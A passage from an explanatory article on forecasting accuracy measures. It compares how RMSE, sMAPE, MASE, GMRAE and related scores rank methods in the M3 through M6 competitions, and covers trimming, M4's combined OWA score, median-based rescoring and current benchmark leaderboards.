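RMSE has a different problem, which is that one very large error can dominate it. Winters' method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern, is last by RMSE with 7,326, while the closely related Holt's method has 1,822. Each method made 18,018 forecasts, and a single one that missed by about 950,000 would be enough to produce this gap. It would also account for most of the difference between their mean absolute errors, 724.5 and 667.9. A single forecast can add at most 0.011 points to an sMAPE averaged over that many forecasts, and the two methods have almost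 the same sMAPE, 13.26% and 13.16%.

Chen and colleagues then trimmed 3% of the errors and ranked the methods again. Theta rose from 11th to 2nd by RMSE, and single exponential smoothing fell from 1st to 8th. Autobox 2 rose from last to 6th by MASE, as its score dropped from 2.15 to 1.60. The trimmed errors, which were probably on series with a small Q, had made up more than a quarter of its total scaled error.

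The table gives the rank correlations between pairs of measures before and after trimming.

| Pair of measures | All errors | After trimming 3% |
|---|---|---|
| sMAPE and MAPE | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| sMAPE and GMRAE | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| sMAPE and MASE | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MASE and GMRAE | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| sMAPE and RMSE | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| GMRAE and RMSE | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| GMRAE and arithmetic mean of RAEs | 0.01 | 0.08 |

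Trimming 3% of the errors removes most of the disagreement between RMSE and the other measures. It hardly changes the disagreement between sMAPE and GMRAE, which must have some other cause. After trimming, RBF still ranks 7th by sMAPE and 20th by GMRAE, most likely because it did relatively well on series with large percentage errors, which count heavily in sMAPE but not in GMRAE.

Trimming doesn't fix the mean of the RAEs. The no-change forecast, Naive2 and single exponential smoothing still take the first three places, with scores of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.06.

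### Do the measures agree?

Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition: Statistical Tests of Results*, formally tested M3's conclusions and found that the accuracy measures were significantly related. They confirmed that complicated methods were no more accurate than simple ones, but held that M3's results did not prove that a combination of methods is better than the individual methods in it.

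Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected to both the method and the conclusions. His work with Collopy had found that the choice of measure could change which method was best, especially with few series, but readers might take a statistically significant agreement to mean that the choice makes little difference.

The M3 rankings support his point about the test. With 23 entries, a rank correlation above about 0.42 is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that two rankings are unrelated, which nobody believed in this case. The correlation between the sMAPE and MASE rankings is 0.59, yet an entry's places in the two rankings are about four apart on average, and three entries differ by 13 places or more.

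Armstrong's other complaint was that Koning and colleagues had compared the combination with the best of its components, whereas in M3 it had been compared with the typical component and had an error 4.7% lower. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the combination of single, Holt and damped smoothing beats the average of its three components on all nine measures. Its sMAPE is 12.02%, against an average of 12.63% for the components. It also beats the best component by sMAPE (12.02% against 12.05% for damped smoothing) and by MASE, but not by GMRAE (0.751 against 0.747) or RMSE.

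M3's conclusion about neural networks may also depend on the choice of measure. The competition had one automated neural network, whose accuracy was average according to *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018). In the rescoring it is 10th by sMAPE, 9th by MASE and 12th by AvgRelMAE, but 3rd by MAPE and 2nd by RMSE. If the organisers had kept the measures of the first M-competition, they might have described the network as promising.

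*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, the large study that found only small discrepancies between measures, sorted them into percentage, relative and scaled measures and found that they agreed best within each group. M3 fits this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the relative measures GMRAE and AvgRelMAE and 0.84 between the percentage measures sMAPE and MAPE. The study may have found more agreement than Chen and colleagues did before trimming because it used average ranks, which a few huge errors can't distort.

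Measures can disagree even when they are computed on many series. The average correlation between measures doubled when Armstrong and Collopy went from 18 series to 90, but on M3's 3,003 series, the correlation between sMAPE and MASE is still only 0.59. Adding series averages out chance variation, but it also brings in more extreme errors and does not remove lasting differences in how the measures score forecasts.

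Using more series may not make the rankings much steadier over time. Castle and colleagues forecast the yearly series of M3 and M4 one step ahead from twelve successive origins, using the no-change forecast and three versions of Theta. The scores varied about as much between origins on M4's 23,000 series as on M3's 645, and the order of the methods sometimes changed. They warn against claiming success based on one sample.

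### M4's combined score

In 1998 Fildes and colleagues had suggested six measures for future competitions, the MdRAE among them. M3 used versions of five of the six. M4 kept only the sMAPE, added MASE, and merged the two into one score, the overall weighted average (OWA). Despite its name, the OWA is a plain average of two ratios. The organisers' rules, as Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, quote them, amount to four steps:

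1. For each series, average the method's symmetric percentage errors over all horizons, and do the same with its scaled errors.
2. Average each of the two results over all 100,000 series.
3. Divide the method's sMAPE by Naive2's sMAPE, and its MASE by Naive2's MASE.
4. Average the two ratios.

In symbols:

OWA = ½ × ( sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2 )

Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The table shows the calculation for Smyl's entry, the runner-up, the organisers' combination of three smoothing methods, and Naive2.

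| Entry | sMAPE | MASE | sMAPE ratio | MASE ratio | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.374% | 1.536 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and others | 11.720% | 1.551 | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| Combination benchmark | 12.555% | 1.663 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.898 |
| Naive2 | 13.564% | 1.912 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Smyl's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than the combination benchmark's, a margin that *The M4 Competition* rounds to "close to 10%". None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the combination, and only one beat Naive2.

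The OWA divides by Naive2's errors only after averaging across series, so one small denominator can't distort it as it can an average of RAEs. However, series with large errors count for more. Suppose Naive2 has a MASE of 1 on one series and 10 on another, and a method has 0.5 and 10.5. Both average 5.5, so the method's ratio is 1, although it halved the error on one series and raised it by only 5% on the other. AvgRelMAE would be 0.72.

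The organisers combined the two measures because they can rank methods differently, though they reported a correlation of about 0.90 between them. A forecast generally scores well on both if it is near the median of the possible outcomes, so averaging them adds little to what the competition tested.

### Scoring M4 with medians

Egrioglu and Fildes rejected the use of averages because the distribution of scores across series is heavily skewed. Smyl's entry has an average sMAPE of 11.37% over the 100,000 series, but a median of 6.27%. When they recalculated the OWA for the ten best entries with medians instead of means, the runner-up became the winner. They also counted how often each entry had the lowest sMAPE of the ten on a series, and how often it forecast the direction of change correctly.

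| Entry | Rank by OWA | Rank by OWA with medians | Best of the ten on | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | 2 | 18.5% of series | 55.8% |
| Montero-Manso and others | 2 | 1 | 11.0% | 55.2% |
| Pawlikowski and others | 3 | 3 | 8.7% | 54.1% |
| Doornik, Castle and Hendry | 9 | 9 | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Pedregal and others | 10 | 8 | 14.2% | 54.5% |

Their conclusion that the rankings changed dramatically overstates their results. With medians instead of means, the new winner's OWA is 0.8037 and Smyl's is 0.8048, practically a tie, and none of the ten entries moves by more than two places. The ranking by sMAPE alone is less stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between the mean and median versions. They describe a correlation of 0.745 on the monthly series as insignificant, but with ten methods any correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level.

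Smyl's winning method led by the mean but nearly tied by the median, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from the difficult series. Whether that deserves first prize depends on the user. A firm whose costs come mostly from its worst forecasts would prefer Smyl's method for this advantage, which the median barely shows.

Counting how often each method scores best ignores how badly it does on the other series. Pedregal's entry had the second-highest number of wins but came 10th by OWA, so it was presumably far off on many other series. Similar methods also split their wins. The direction figures are all so close to 50% that they barely separate the entries. They also compare each forecast with the actual value one period earlier, which the forecaster knew only for the first horizon.

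In these recalculations, nine of the ten best entries have a median-based OWA between 0.98 and 1.08 on the 4,227 daily series, so they did about as well there as repeating the last value. Only Pawlikowski's entry, at 0.71, was clearly better. The daily results matter for every measure that uses a no-change benchmark, but they have almost no effect on the overall ranking because these series make up 4% of the collection.

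M4 also invited teams to give an interval for each forecast that should contain the actual value 95% of the time. The score for one interval is its width, plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it, all divided by the series' Q. If Q is 5 and the actual value is 112, an interval from 90 to 110 scores (20 + 40 × 2) / 5 = 20, while one from 85 to 115 scores 30 / 5 = 6. This works better than counting how many intervals contain the actual value, because a team can't do well by submitting very wide intervals.

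### Squared errors in M5, probabilities in M6

M5 dropped the sMAPE. Its data were the daily unit sales of the retailer Walmart, in 42,840 series that ranged from one product in one store to the total of all ten stores. Many of the product series are mostly zeros. As the organisers explain in *M5 accuracy competition* (2020), absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero on such series, and they wanted forecasts of average demand. They therefore chose the RMSSE, with its squared errors, and weighted each series by its sales in dollars over the last 28 days before the test:

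WRMSSE = sum over series of (weight × RMSSE)

If one product brought in $900 and another $100, a method with RMSSEs of 0.8 and 1.2 on them would have a weighted score of 0.84. The data had twelve equally weighted levels of detail, so the single series for all sales had as much weight as the 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores combined. An sMAPE averaged over all the series would have depended mostly on the product series, where sMAPE works worst.

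In M6, which ran from 2022 to 2023, the teams forecast 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset they gave the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would be in the lowest fifth of the hundred, the second fifth, and so on. They did not forecast prices, for which a forecast of no change is so hard to beat. The ranked probability score compares these probabilities, added up from the lowest fifth to the highest, with what happened. Lower scores are better, and a team that gave every fifth a probability of 20% would score 0.16. The teams also submitted investment positions, which the organisers judged by return relative to risk to see whether better forecasts lead to better investments. They found only a limited connection.

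The MdRAE has not been among the official measures of any M-competition since M3.

### What current benchmarks report

Benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models have moved away from both measures, though modified forms of the sMAPE are still in use. For example, fev-bench uses Winsorized MASE ratios.

OpenTS, an online leaderboard, instead awards medals to forecasting methods. Its ranking for *univariate time series* covers 8,068 series and uses three measures: the mean absolute error, the mean square error and the msMAPE. For each of the 24,204 combinations of series and measure, the methods with the three lowest errors win gold, silver and bronze.

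A medal count can use the mean squared error across series of any size, because it never averages the errors of different series. It also needs no limit on extreme ratios, since a disastrous forecast is treated no worse than a fourth place. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much better the winner was. In M4, for example, ranking the ten best entries by gold medals would have moved the tenth-placed method up to second.
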